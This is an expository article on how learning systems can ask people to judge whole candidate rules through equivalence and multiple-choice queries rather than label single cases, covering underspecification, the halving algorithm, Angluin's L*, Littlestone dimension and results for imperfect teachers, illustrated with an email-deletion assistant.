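# Asking People to Judge Whole Rules Instead of Labelling Single Cases: Equivalence Queries and Choosing Among Candidate Hypotheses

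## Background: why a system might ask about a rule instead of a case

A machine-learning system that learns from examples often finds several rules that fit them equally well. If the rules give different answers on new cases, the system cannot tell from the examples which rule is right and has to ask the person who supplied them. It can show a single case and ask for the correct answer, such as "yes, delete this email", which is called an instance label. It can also show whole rules and ask the person to choose one, approve one, or name a case where a rule goes wrong. Researchers call a complete rule, one that gives an answer for every possible case, a hypothesis, so a reply about whole rules is hypothesis-level feedback.

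Both approaches date from the 1980s, and Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) covers them in one formal model. Later work on active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the system picks its own questions, has mostly asked for labels for single cases.

### Underspecification

Data underspecify a rule when many different rules fit them equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give an example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Suppose every training picture of a cow has a grassy background and every picture of a camel has a sandy one. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds both label these pictures correctly, but they disagree about a cow in the desert. The label of one such picture would show which classifier the user wants, but the training set contains none. The same problem occurs with medical images. Many X-rays of patients with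 a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that treats it, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain and then fail on untreated patients.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pairs of networks disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs, but on 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in performance when the team tested them on images from a type of camera absent from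 the training data. If flawed data had led every copy to learn the same wrong rule, the copies would have failed in the same way. The variation means that the training data was compatible with several rules, and the random seed determined which one each copy learned.

Instructions can also be incomplete or ambiguous. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, compared fully described tasks with versions in which some information was missing or ambiguous. When that information concerned constraints on how to do the work, the agents finished only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. A user who checked only whether the tasks were finished would have seen little difference.

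### Noticing that the data are ambiguous

A system that keeps only one rule cannot detect that other rules would have fitted its training data equally well. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the open problems of AI safety, under the name inductive ambiguity identification. The system should detect when its training data leave an answer open, and consult a person only then. The paper illustrates the problem with a parable about a US army neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues a similar story from his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects very accurately from the size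 of the air bubbles in the microscope slides, because the staff had prepared each species on a different day.

The standard remedy is to keep a candidate set (called the version space in the technical literature) of every hypothesis that still fits everything the person has said. For each new case, the system compares the candidates' answers. If they all agree, it gives that answer. If they differ, the case is a distinguishing case, so the system asks the person for the label and removes every candidate that got it wrong. In the tank example, the system would ask about a bright picture of an American tank, because the brightness rule and the tank-type rule disagree about it. A framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", guarantees that the system asks only a limited number of times and otherwise makes no serious mistakes, provided the candidate set contains a correct rule from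 the start. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple families of rules, such as small finite sets.

Even a system that detects ambiguities well may ask about the wrong ones first. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that starts by asking its programmers about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things in its data need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest.

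With language models, the problem often arises before there is anything to ask about, because the model never produces the rival rules. A common way to build a candidate set for a programming task is to have a model write the program several times and group the results by behaviour. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tried this with three models from 2025 on deliberately vague versions of simple Python exercises. With ten programs per task, all ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, the ten programs agreed on a wrong reading. For example, one exercise asks for the maximum of a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number, but the exercise's tests required the largest integer. Because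 the programs agreed, there was no disagreement to prompt a question. When programs did disagree, asking helped. On the ambiguous tasks, clarifying questions to a simulated user raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% on the original wording.

### Why the separating cases are hard to label

The candidate rules agree on the data, so they disagree mostly on cases that the data lack. Some of these cases are unusual but easy to label, such as a cow in the desert. Others are borderline, and even a person who knows exactly what a cow is may hesitate over them. If the system constructs its own cases, many will be meaningless. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) gives the example of a classifier for black-and-white pictures of flowers. A grid of N by N pixels allows 2 to the power N×N pictures, and the vast majority of them do not show a flower of any species.

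The best-known evidence on this point is an experiment that Eric Baum and Kevin Lang reported in 1992. They wanted to teach a computer to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5s and 7s, with an algorithm that starts from one example of each. In theory, the algorithm draws a line between the two images, asks for the label of the image halfway along, moves to the half where the label must change, and repeats until it has located a point on the boundary. Enough of these points determine the whole dividing surface. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe the typical query as a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, and report that people's responses were very inconsistent. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, similarly describes hybrid characters with no natural meaning.

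*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) gives a closer account of the experiment. Baum and Lang expected labelling one flashed image after another to be error-prone, so they instead had subjects move through the range of images with a mouse and click on the one that seemed to be at the very edge of recognisability. This method did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional real digits. It also did worse than a baseline that used no human answers and cut the line between the two starting images at its midpoint, at a right angle. Only a randomly tilted cut did worse than the subjects' answers. Baum and Lang concluded that the question was beyond human competence.

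Many researchers took the experiment as proof that questions about machine-made cases are useless in practice. Bary objects that finding the boundary between two digits is an unnatural task, that other questions would suit people better, and that the algorithm used no further real examples. The objection is fair, because the experiment is good evidence that people cannot say precisely where a concept ends, but much weaker evidence about ordinary yes-or-no labels. Better pictures also help. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) used a neural network to produce a row of realistic images that change gradually from one class to the other, and asked people to mark where the change happens. They found that people could do this effectively, and that adding these marks improved a classifier more than labels of single images alone.

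### Forms of question

Between a bare label and a verdict on a whole rule there are several intermediate forms. The mixed list from the programming exercise serves to show most of them. They run from the narrowest question to the widest:

- Label a case. The system presents one case and the person answers yes or no: "Is 7.5 the right result for this list?" The technical name is a membership query.
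- Choose an output for a case. Given a list that contains 3, 7.5 and "pear", should the function return 3, 7.5 or "pear"? The person still thinks about one case, but a single answer can separate more than two groups of rules.
- Choose among described behaviours. Should the function return the largest integer, the largest number of any kind, or the last word in alphabetical order? Each description covers a whole class of lists, but may leave other matters open, such as what to do with an empty list.
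- Choose among rules. The system shows complete candidates, for instance three programs, and asks which one the person means. Each option now fixes the answer for every possible list. A choice among rules or among described behaviours is a multiple-choice query.
- Accept a rule or give a counterexample. The system proposes one complete rule, and the person either replies "correct" or supplies a case on which the proposal and the intended rule differ. This is an equivalence query, and it leaves the search for a telling case to the person.

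### An example with four rules

Suppose an email assistant has watched its user clear an inbox. Every message the user deleted was more than a year old, came from a mailing list, had stayed unopened and had no attachment. Every message the user kept was recent, came from an individual, had been read and carried an attachment. Four simple rules fit these data, one for each feature. Two well-chosen emails are enough to tell them apart:

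| Delete an email if it... | An old newsletter, opened, with an attachment | An old personal email, unopened, with an attachment |
|---|---|---|
| is older than a year | delete | delete |
| comes from a mailing list | delete | keep |
| is unopened | keep | delete |
| has no attachment | keep | keep |

Each row has its own pattern of answers, so two labels identify the rule. Two yes-or-no questions can separate at most four rules, because each answer at best halves the candidate set. Halving can save many labels when there are many candidates. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows that for the simplest kind of rule, a cut-off point on a line, a task that needs a million randomly chosen labels may need only about 20 well-chosen ones.

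A multiple-choice query settles the matter with one answer: the assistant lists the four rules and the user picks one.

Proposing the rules one at a time is less predictable. Say the user means "no attachment" and the assistant first proposes "older than a year". The user might object that an old personal email, opened and with an attachment, should stay. The other three rules would also keep that email, so this counterexample eliminates only the proposed rule. If the user objects to the mailing-list and unopened rules in the same way, the assistant needs three rejections before only one candidate remains. The user might instead have said that a recent personal email, opened and without an attachment, should go. Only the attachment rule deletes that email, so this one reply eliminates the other three candidates. Both replies are truthful, but a user who sees only the proposed rule can't tell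 which would help more.

All of this assumes that the intended rule is among the four. If the user really wants to delete only old newsletters, the two labels will be "delete" and "keep", and the assistant will settle on the mailing-list rule and delete last week's newsletter, even though the user answered both questions correctly. The user could have objected if the assistant had shown a list of rules with the option "none of these", or had proposed the mailing-list rule on its own.

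### Three costs

The example counts only the number of questions, but the effort each one takes also matters. Labelling can be slow. Settles cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording takes up to 400 times as long as the recording itself. Reading rules can be slow too. Four one-line email rules take seconds to read, but four long programs might take an afternoon. Taylor and colleagues warn that people may need more transparent hypotheses before they can supply counterexamples efficiently. Sometimes a rule is easier to show than a case. Angluin remarks that a system may have difficulty producing a simulated X-ray with exactly the features it wants to ask about, and that a question in a higher-level description language may then be more reasonable.

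Errors are the remaining factor, and they can reverse a comparison that looks settled on the other two. If the email user mislabels one case in twenty, and the errors are independent, both labels will be right about 90% of the time. The single multiple-choice answer is then safer only if the user picks the wrong rule less than about one time in ten. People do not always guess when they are unsure. Huang, Li and colleagues note in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* that people decline difficult label requests until they have gathered enough information to decide. A reply of "I don't know" at least leaves the set of candidate rules unchanged.

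Angluin doubted that one could reasonably expect human experts to answer equivalence queries correctly. The main danger when asking about a whole rule is false acceptance, in which a person approves a wrong hypothesis. A false acceptance ends the questioning, whereas a wrong label may be discovered later, when no remaining rule fits all the answers.

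## Mathematical results: learning from accepted rules and counterexamples

The mathematical theory of equivalence queries assumes that the teacher always answers correctly, so it does not cover the danger of false acceptance. Its results concern how many questions a learner needs. That number varies enormously between families of rules, and it also depends on which rules the learner may propose and whether it may ask for labels as well.

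### Angluin's model

In Angluin's model, a rule is the set of cases that receive the answer "yes". The learner knows the list of candidate rules, which may be infinite, and the teacher has one of them in mind. The teacher answers each equivalence query with either "yes" or "no" and, if the answer is "no", gives a counterexample. To succeed, the learner must eventually stop and give a single final answer that is exactly the intended rule.

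Angluin illustrates the model with poker. Each case consists of two five-card hands, and the intended rule is "the first hand beats the second". In a membership query, the learner asks about two particular hands, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the teacher answers "no". In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could show that this rule includes too much by giving the same two hands, since the pair of twos fits the rule but loses. The teacher could also show that it leaves something out by giving a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, since the queen-high hand wins without any equal cards.

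The teacher may choose any valid counterexample, so a method must work even with the least helpful one. (Teachers who choose at random are a different matter.) Angluin also defines four other questions about whole rules. For the email assistant, they would look like this:

| Query | Question to the user | Counterexample if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Would you delete every email that this rule deletes? | An email that only the rule deletes |
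| Superset | Does this rule delete every email that you would delete? | An email that only you would delete |
| Disjointness | Would you keep every email that this rule deletes? | An email that you and the rule both delete |
| Exhaustiveness | Do you or the rule, or both, delete every email? | An email that you and the rule both keep |

A subset query checks for only one kind of error. A user who worries mainly about losing emails might need nothing more.

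### The halving algorithm

The simplest strategy is to propose the candidates one at a time. With N candidates, this can take N − 1 rejections, as it did when each of the email user's counterexamples eliminated only the proposed rule.

The halving algorithm avoids this by proposing a rule that decides each possible case by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample the teacher picks is a case on which the majority is wrong, so it eliminates at least half of those candidates. The learner therefore needs at most log₂ N counterexamples, or about 20 for a million candidates.

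With the four email rules, the assistant would first propose "delete an email if at least three of these are true: it is older than a year, it comes from a mailing list, it is unopened, it has no attachment". Any counterexample leaves at most two candidates. If two remain, the assistant proposes deleting only the emails that both would delete, and a second counterexample leaves one. Two counterexamples are always enough to identify the rule, whereas proposing the four rules one at a time could take three.

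The "at least three" rule is not one of the four candidates, and the assistant does not expect it to be right. It proposes the rule because any counterexample to it would be informative. This is why the halving algorithm must be allowed to propose rules from outside the candidate set. The drawback is that the user has to judge a rule more complicated than any of the candidates. With a million candidates, the majority vote may have no short description.

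Sometimes an ordinary candidate works just as well. Maass and Turan (1992), in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*, consider rules with a single cut-off. Suppose the user deletes every email above a certain age, and there are 1,000 possible ages. A learner that always proposes the cut-off halfway between the known limits needs at most 9 counterexamples. A learner that always proposes the most cautious rule that fits the data may need 999, because each counterexample may move the cut-off by only one day. Both learners propose rules that fit everything the user has said, so fitting the data is not enough to make a rule worth asking about.

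The halving algorithm must also keep track of every remaining candidate, which Angluin considers computationally infeasible for most families of rules. Angluin describes a shortcut for one family, k-CNF formulas, in which several conditions must all hold and each condition is a list of at most k alternatives, such as "old or unopened". The learner begins by requiring every possible condition. Each counterexample is a case that the proposal wrongly rejects, and the learner deletes the conditions that this case violates. The resulting proposal is always identical to the majority vote, although the learner never lists the candidates. With n features, the learner needs at most (2n + 1)ᵏ counterexamples, or 441 for ten features and two alternatives per condition.

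### Counterexamples and mistakes

A learner can collect counterexamples without showing anyone a rule. Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) studied a learner that predicts the answer to each case in a sequence, then finds out whether it was right. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible, even if an opponent chooses the cases.

A learner's current predictions for all possible cases make up a complete rule, and each mistake is a counterexample to that rule. A method for equivalence queries can therefore make predictions by following its latest proposal until it makes a mistake, then treating the mistake as the teacher's reply. A method for prediction can likewise answer the need for proposals by submitting the rule it currently follows. If the learner may propose any rule, the best limit it can guarantee on its number of mistakes equals the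 best limit it can guarantee on the number of counterexamples. An email assistant that acts and accepts corrections learns from the same information as one that shows its rule and invites objections. The first assistant's user doesn't have to read a rule, but the assistant gets each counterexample only by handling an email wrongly.

Littlestone also showed how to calculate this smallest number, now called the Littlestone dimension. The calculation uses trees in which each branching point holds a case, with one branch for "yes" and another for "no". A tree is valid if the answers along each path match at least one candidate rule. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest valid tree whose paths are all equally long.

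An opponent can force that many mistakes by presenting the case at the top of the tree, declaring the learner's prediction wrong, and following the branch for the opposite answer to the next case. The learner can limit its mistakes to that number by dividing the remaining candidates, for each new case, into those that give "yes" and those that give "no", and predicting the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates by at least one. For the four email rules, the two emails that distinguished them form a tree of depth two, so the dimension is 2 and the halving algorithm could not guarantee fewer than two mistakes.

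In general, the dimension is at most log₂ N and may be far smaller. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of rules that each accept a single real number. There are infinitely many of them, but the dimension is 1, because a learner can predict "no" until its first mistake, which reveals the rule. The dimension is infinite for cut-offs on the real line, because an opponent can keep asking about points ever closer to the boundary. The halving algorithm is not always optimal. Maass and Turan constructed a family of rules in which a learner can identify the correct rule from two counterexamples, while the halving algorithm needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the family's size.

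Maass and Turan also compared counterexamples with labels. Each label at best halves the set of N candidates, so a learner that uses only labels needs at least log₂ N labels in the worst case. The halving algorithm needs at most log₂ N counterexamples, so a learner that can propose any rule needs no more counterexamples in the worst case than a label-only learner needs labels. This is the clearest mathematical argument for asking about rules, but a verdict on an arbitrarily complicated rule counts as one question in it, the same as a verdict on one email.

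### When the learner may propose only candidate rules

A system might be able to show only rules of a certain form, for example because nobody could read the others. This restriction can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Suppose the intended rule accepts exactly one string of n bits, like a lock with one correct code, and the learner may propose only rules of this type. The teacher can reject each proposed code and give that same code as the counterexample, since the proposal accepts it and the intended rule does not. Each reply eliminates only one candidate, so with 2ⁿ possible codes the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is more than a million for 20 bits. Asking for labels on single strings doesn't help either, because the teacher can answer "no" to every code until only one remains.

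If the learner may also propose the rule that accepts nothing, one query is enough, because the only possible counterexample is the correct code. This proposal amounts to asking for an example that the correct rule accepts, which a person may find much easier than judging a million suggestions. A superset query has the same effect, because the teacher must name a case that the proposal has missed. For some families, no query of this kind helps. Angluin describes one, the double sunflower, in which a learner who can use all six types of query may still need N − 1 of them for N candidates.

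The code example is artificial, but Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that the same difficulty affects several standard families of rules, including finite automata, DNF formulas and CNF formulas. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a sequence of symbols, moves between a limited number of states, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in the right state. A DNF formula accepts a case that meets at least one of several combinations of conditions, such as "old and from a mailing list, or unopened and without an attachment". A CNF formula accepts a case only if every condition holds, but each condition may offer any number of alternatives. For all of these families, no method that uses only equivalence queries can guarantee success in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

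The proof relies on what Angluin calls approximate fingerprints. The teacher starts with a large set of possible target rules and does not commit to any of them. For every proposal of reasonable length, there is a case on which almost all of the targets disagree with it. The teacher replies "no" and gives that case, which eliminates only the targets that agree with the proposal on it. These are so few that more than half of the targets survive any polynomial number of replies. The learner then cannot determine which remaining target is correct, however much computing power it has.

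For finite automata, Angluin uses sequences that consist of n blocks, each with two halves of n bits. A target rule picks one position in each block and requires the two halves to agree there. There are n choices for each of the n blocks, so there are nⁿ target rules, and an automaton of modest size can check any one of them. Now consider two kinds of sequence:

- In a perfect sequence, the two halves of every block are identical. All of the target rules accept it.
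- In a bad sequence, the two halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. At most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of the target rules accept it, which is less than one in a million when n is 50.

A small automaton cannot store the whole first half of a block while it reads the second. If it accepts every perfect sequence, it must treat some very different halves as the same, and so accept a bad sequence as well. The teacher can therefore answer any small automaton with a counterexample that eliminates few or no targets. A perfect sequence that the automaton rejects eliminates none, and a bad sequence that it accepts eliminates at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of them.

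The argument for DNF formulas is similar. Every short DNF formula either accepts some case with very few features or rejects some case with nearly all of them. Angluin chose a set of target formulas almost all of which classify such a case the other way, so the teacher can again reply with a case that eliminates very few of them. The result for CNF formulas follows by swapping "and" and "or".

The halving algorithm is consistent with these results. It would need few counterexamples here too, but it would have to propose the majority vote of the targets, which in these families has no polynomial-size representation in the permitted form. The theorem holds without unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but it depends on the permitted form of the proposals and on a teacher who may give unhelpful counterexamples. It does not rule out learning the same families approximately from random examples.

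### Adding labels

Labels can make up for unhelpful counterexamples. Angluin gives a method for DNF formulas that are monotone, which means that they mention only the presence of features and never their absence. Say the user wants to delete emails that are old and from a mailing list, and also emails that are unopened and without an attachment. If the assistant treats "without an attachment" as a feature in its own right, the rule is monotone. The method then works as follows:

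1. The assistant proposes to delete nothing. The user objects with an old, unopened newsletter that has an attachment.
2. The assistant removes one feature at a time and asks for a label. A recent, unopened newsletter with an attachment should stay, so age matters. An old, unopened personal email with an attachment should stay too, so the mailing list matters. An old newsletter that the user has opened should still go, so "unopened" was irrelevant.
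3. The assistant proposes to delete old emails from mailing lists. The user objects with a recent personal email that is unopened and has no attachment.
4. Two more labels show that both of these features are necessary. The assistant adds the combination to its rule, and the user accepts.

This takes three proposals and five labels. Learning a formula with m combinations and n features takes at most m + 1 proposals and mn labels. Each counterexample shows the learner a combination it has missed, and the labels show which of the example's features belong to that combination.

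Both kinds of question are necessary. Equivalence queries alone are not enough, because the 1990 theorem also applies to monotone formulas. Angluin also proved that a teacher who only says "no", without a counterexample, can force an exponential number of questions even if the learner can also ask for labels. A user who only rejects a rule may therefore help very little.

The best-known method that combines labels with equivalence queries is L*, which Angluin published in 1987. It finds the exact finite automaton in polynomial time. Labels alone are not enough, because an automaton may accept only one string, and the learner might have to try every string of that length to find it. The 1990 result shows that equivalence queries alone are not enough either.

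*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, works through a small example. An automaton reads sequences of a's and b's and accepts a sequence if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The automaton is like a lamp with two buttons. Button a does nothing, and button b moves a hidden switch through a cycle of four positions. The lamp is on only when the switch is in the last position. From a label, the learner finds out whether the lamp is on after a particular sequence of presses.

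L* keeps a list of sequences of presses that lead to different states, called access words, and a list of further sequences of presses that tell those states apart, called test words. At first both lists contain only the empty sequence. The lamp is off at the start, after a, and after b, so the learner has no evidence of a second state and proposes that the lamp is always off. The teacher gives the counterexample bbb, after which the lamp is on.

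The learner now looks for where its model goes wrong. The model treats one press of b as equivalent to no press, so under the model, removing the first b from bbb should not change the result. The lamp is on after bbb but off after bb, so the learner adds b as a new access word and bb as the test word that distinguishes it from the start.

The second model has two states, and b switches between them. The lamp is off in both, so bbb is again a counterexample. This time the model treats bb as equivalent to no press. Removing those two presses from bbb leaves b, and the lamp is off after b, so bb leads to a third state and b becomes a test word. The learner then checks where another press would lead from there, and finds that the lamp is on after bbb, unlike in any state it knows. It adds a fourth state without needing another objection. Its table now looks like this:

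| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after b | Lamp after bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| bb | off | on | off |
| bbb | on | off | off |

After bbbb, the three results are the same as at the start, so the learner concludes that the fourth press completes the cycle. Its third proposal is correct.

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most m proposals for an automaton with m states. Filling in the table takes at most m²(1 + k) labels for an alphabet of k symbols. The learner can find the faulty point in a counterexample of length n by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about log₂ n labels per counterexample. The slides *Angluins Algorithm* describe the original version of L*, which instead adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the table. For the lamp, that version would need one counterexample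 instead of two, because the sequences b, bb and bbb would all enter the table at once.

Asking for a single label can sometimes roughly halve the number of counterexamples a learner needs. Maass and Turan describe a family of rules with one rule for each subset of n items, where the label of an extra item shows whether the subset contains more than half of them. With equivalence queries alone, the learner may need n counterexamples. If it first asks for the extra item's label, it knows whether to start by proposing a rule that selects none of the n items or all of them, and about n/2 counterexamples are then enough.

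### Replacing the teacher's verdict with random cases

All of these methods need someone who can recognise a correct rule and give a counterexample to any incorrect one. Angluin doubted that human experts could do this and offered a substitute in the 1988 paper. The learner draws random cases, obtains their correct labels, and compares these with the labels its proposed rule gives. If the labels differ on any case, that case serves as the counterexample; otherwise, the learner accepts the rule.

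The number of cases depends on two choices. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error rate that the learner is prepared to tolerate, and the confidence parameter δ is the probability with which it may fail to achieve this. For its i-th proposal, the learner checks

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

cases, rounded up. A rule that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases passes q independent checks with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^q. With the number of checks in the formula, this is at most δ/2 for the first proposal, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however many proposals the learner makes.

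For a tolerated error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, checking the first proposed rule takes up to 369 labelled cases instead of one question about the rule. Each later proposal can take about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth can take 993. Ten proposals could take 6,813 labels in total, though a check stops as soon as it finds a disagreement. These cases come from ordinary use, so they should be easier to label than the artificial ones a learner constructs to separate its candidates. A learner using L* also has to ask about constructed cases.

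In exchange, the learner may accept a rule that is slightly wrong. A rule that is wrong on one case in a thousand has a 69% chance of passing 369 checks, and a rule that is wrong on one case in ten thousand has a 96% chance. In poker, a straight flush occurs in about one hand in 65,000. There is about a 1% chance that 369 random deals include one, so a rule that ranks straight flushes wrongly would almost certainly pass. A poker player who reads the rule might notice the error at once, but experiments would have to test whether people actually find such faults. Reducing the tolerated error rate to one in ten thousand would increase the number of cases in the first check to 36,889.

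The guarantee also counts all errors equally. An email assistant that wrongly deletes one message in a thousand easily meets a 1% limit, even if that message is always a contract or a tax bill. The limit holds only for cases like those in the sample. If the user changes jobs and starts to receive different emails, a rule that passed every check may be wrong much more often.

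## Mathematical results when the teacher is limited or mistaken

The worst-case results assume a teacher who reads the whole rule, never makes a mistake, and picks the least helpful counterexample. Few users would deliberately pick an unhelpful counterexample, and learning is much faster when the teacher doesn't do this. But many users will read only part of a rule or overlook a fault in it, which can leave the learner with a wrong rule however well it chooses its questions.

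### Random counterexamples

In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) studied a teacher who picks each counterexample at random from the cases on which the proposed and intended rules differ. The learner knows how common each case is. A learner that may propose only its N candidate rules can need about N proposals if the teacher always picks the least helpful counterexample. With a random teacher, their method needs at most log₂ N proposals on average, whichever candidate is right, which is about 20 proposals for a million candidates.

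The lock with a single correct code, which could take more than a million proposals in the worst case, becomes easy. A wrong code and the correct code disagree on exactly two strings, which are the two codes. If all strings are equally common, the teacher names the correct code half the time. The learner therefore sees it after at most two rejections on average, and its next proposal is right.

If some codes are more common than others, it matters which one the learner proposes. In *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018), the learner takes the majority vote of its candidates, as in the halving algorithm, but proposes the candidate that agrees with this vote most often. For the lock, the majority rejects every code, so the learner proposes the rarest code. The correct code is then at least as common as the proposed one, so the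 teacher names it at least half the time.

In general, the counterexample has at least a 50% chance of being a case on which the intended rule disagrees with the majority. Such a case eliminates at least half of the candidates, so a counterexample eliminates at least a quarter of them on average. The expected number of counterexamples is at most log₄⸝₃ N, or about 48 for a million candidates. This guarantee is weaker than Angluin and Dohrn's, but the method takes less computation, and the user only has to judge candidate rules.

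### Symmetric counterexamples

People don't pick cases at random either. A user might name the simplest error, or the first one they notice. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) covers many such habits with one condition, symmetry. A teacher is symmetric if swapping the proposed rule and the intended rule never changes the probability of any counterexample. The teacher's choice may still depend on earlier proposals.

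A user who scrolls through the inbox from the newest email and reports the first error is symmetric, because the first email on which two rules disagree is the same whichever rule is intended. A random teacher is symmetric too. The worst-case teacher for the lock is not, because it always repeats the proposed code, so swapping the proposed and correct codes would change its reply. A user who notices wrongly deleted emails but never wrongly kept ones is not symmetric either.

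For a finite candidate set with Littlestone dimension d, Braverman and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the intended rule with at most 2d + 1 proposals on average, using only candidate rules. For every such set, some symmetric teacher forces at least d/2 proposals. The lock has dimension 1, so the limit is three proposals. The four email rules have dimension 2, so the limit is five, which is no better than proposing them one at a time. The result is useful for large sets with a small dimension.

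The proof starts from a case on which two candidates, A and B, disagree. Answering "yes" leaves one group of candidates, and answering "no" leaves another. At most one of these groups can still have dimension d, because two trees of depth d below the same case would form a tree of depth d + 1. So the case lowers the dimension in at least one of two situations, when A is proposed and B is intended or the other way round. Because the teacher is symmetric, the probabilities of no progress in the two situations add up to at most 1. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that the learner can randomize its proposals so that the next counterexample lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, whichever candidate is right. Each step down takes at most two proposals on average, and one more confirms the result.

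The learner has to know how the teacher chooses cases to work out the right probabilities, and an email assistant would have to estimate this. The candidate set must also be finite. If the lock has infinitely many codes, there may be no rarest one to propose. For any sequence of proposals, the correct code may be so rare that the teacher almost always repeats the proposed one, so no limit holds for every possible code. Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, recover a limit of roughly d, up to logarithmic factors, by assuming that the intended rule is also drawn from a fixed probability distribution and averaging over it.

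Users often flag an error without correcting it. With only two possible answers, this doesn't matter, because "wrong" reveals the right one. But if an assistant sorts emails into k folders, "wrong folder" rules out only one. Braverman and colleagues show that the expected number of proposals is then at most of order d × k × log k, and that some families of rules need that many. Asking the user to name the right folder can therefore cut the number of proposals by a factor that grows slightly faster than k.

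### Reviewing part of a rule

Many rules are too large to read. In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) consider a biologist helping to build a family tree of many species. At each step, the learner picks a few species at random, such as dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra, and shows how its current tree arranges them. The biologist either accepts this small tree or corrects one detail, for example by saying that dolphins and whales belong in a group that excludes zebras. Six species contain 20 groups of three, so the biologist has 20 details to choose from when making a correction.

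The number of corrections a learner needs can depend heavily on which errors the person points out. Suppose a user wants to delete every email in a list of 20, aged from one to 20 weeks, and the assistant is trying to learn the minimum age for deletion. It starts by deleting nothing and lowers the minimum only as far as each correction requires. A user who always corrects the most glaring error will first point to the 20-week-old email, then to the 19-week-old one, and so on. After ten corrections, the assistant will still wrongly keep the other ten emails. Pointing to the one-week-old email would have fixed the whole list with a single correction. Dasgupta and Luby call correcting the most glaring error a natural tendency, but it gives the learner the least information.

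They also prove a limit that holds for any habit. If each display has c details, the learner finds a rule that is right on all but a fraction ε of displays, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of steps proportional to

(c/ε) × log(N/δ).

The user cannot stall progress forever by correcting the same details, because the learner keeps every correction, so the user eventually has to correct other errors.

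When the biologist accepts a small tree as part of the rule, the learner records all 20 details as correct. This saves a lot of work if the biologist has checked them all. If one of them is wrong, the learner has recorded false information and eliminates the right tree from its candidates, but the questioning continues.

*Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) lets the learner choose a sample of cases and ask for one that its rule gets wrong. An email assistant could show the emails it would keep and ask whether any should go, then show those it would delete and ask whether any should stay. If the rule is wrong on 20 out of 1,000 emails, the assistant can find the correct label for every email in 21 rounds of at most two questions each. The first 20 rounds each reveal an error, and in the last the user confirms that no others remain. Labelling the emails one at a time would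 take 1,000 questions. The user still has to look through long lists, so how much effort this saves depends on how much faster people can scan for errors than label each email.

Balcan and Hanneke's method also works when no candidate is entirely right. In that case, eliminating a rule after one error would eventually remove even the best candidate, so their version of the halving algorithm asks for errors of the majority vote in many small samples. With 90 samples, it eliminates candidates only if more than 30 samples contain an error. It then removes every candidate that is wrong on more than 10 of the reported cases, which is at least a quarter of the candidates. If the best candidate is wrong on 1% of emails, each sample contains only six emails, so the best candidate makes no error in most samples and is likely to survive.

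The advantage of asking for errors over asking for labels shrinks as the best available rule gets worse. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, asking for errors takes about a hundredth as many questions as labelling random cases if the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases, and about a thirtieth if it is wrong on 3%. These results still assume that when a user reports no errors in a sample, there are none.

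### Weighting candidates instead of eliminating them

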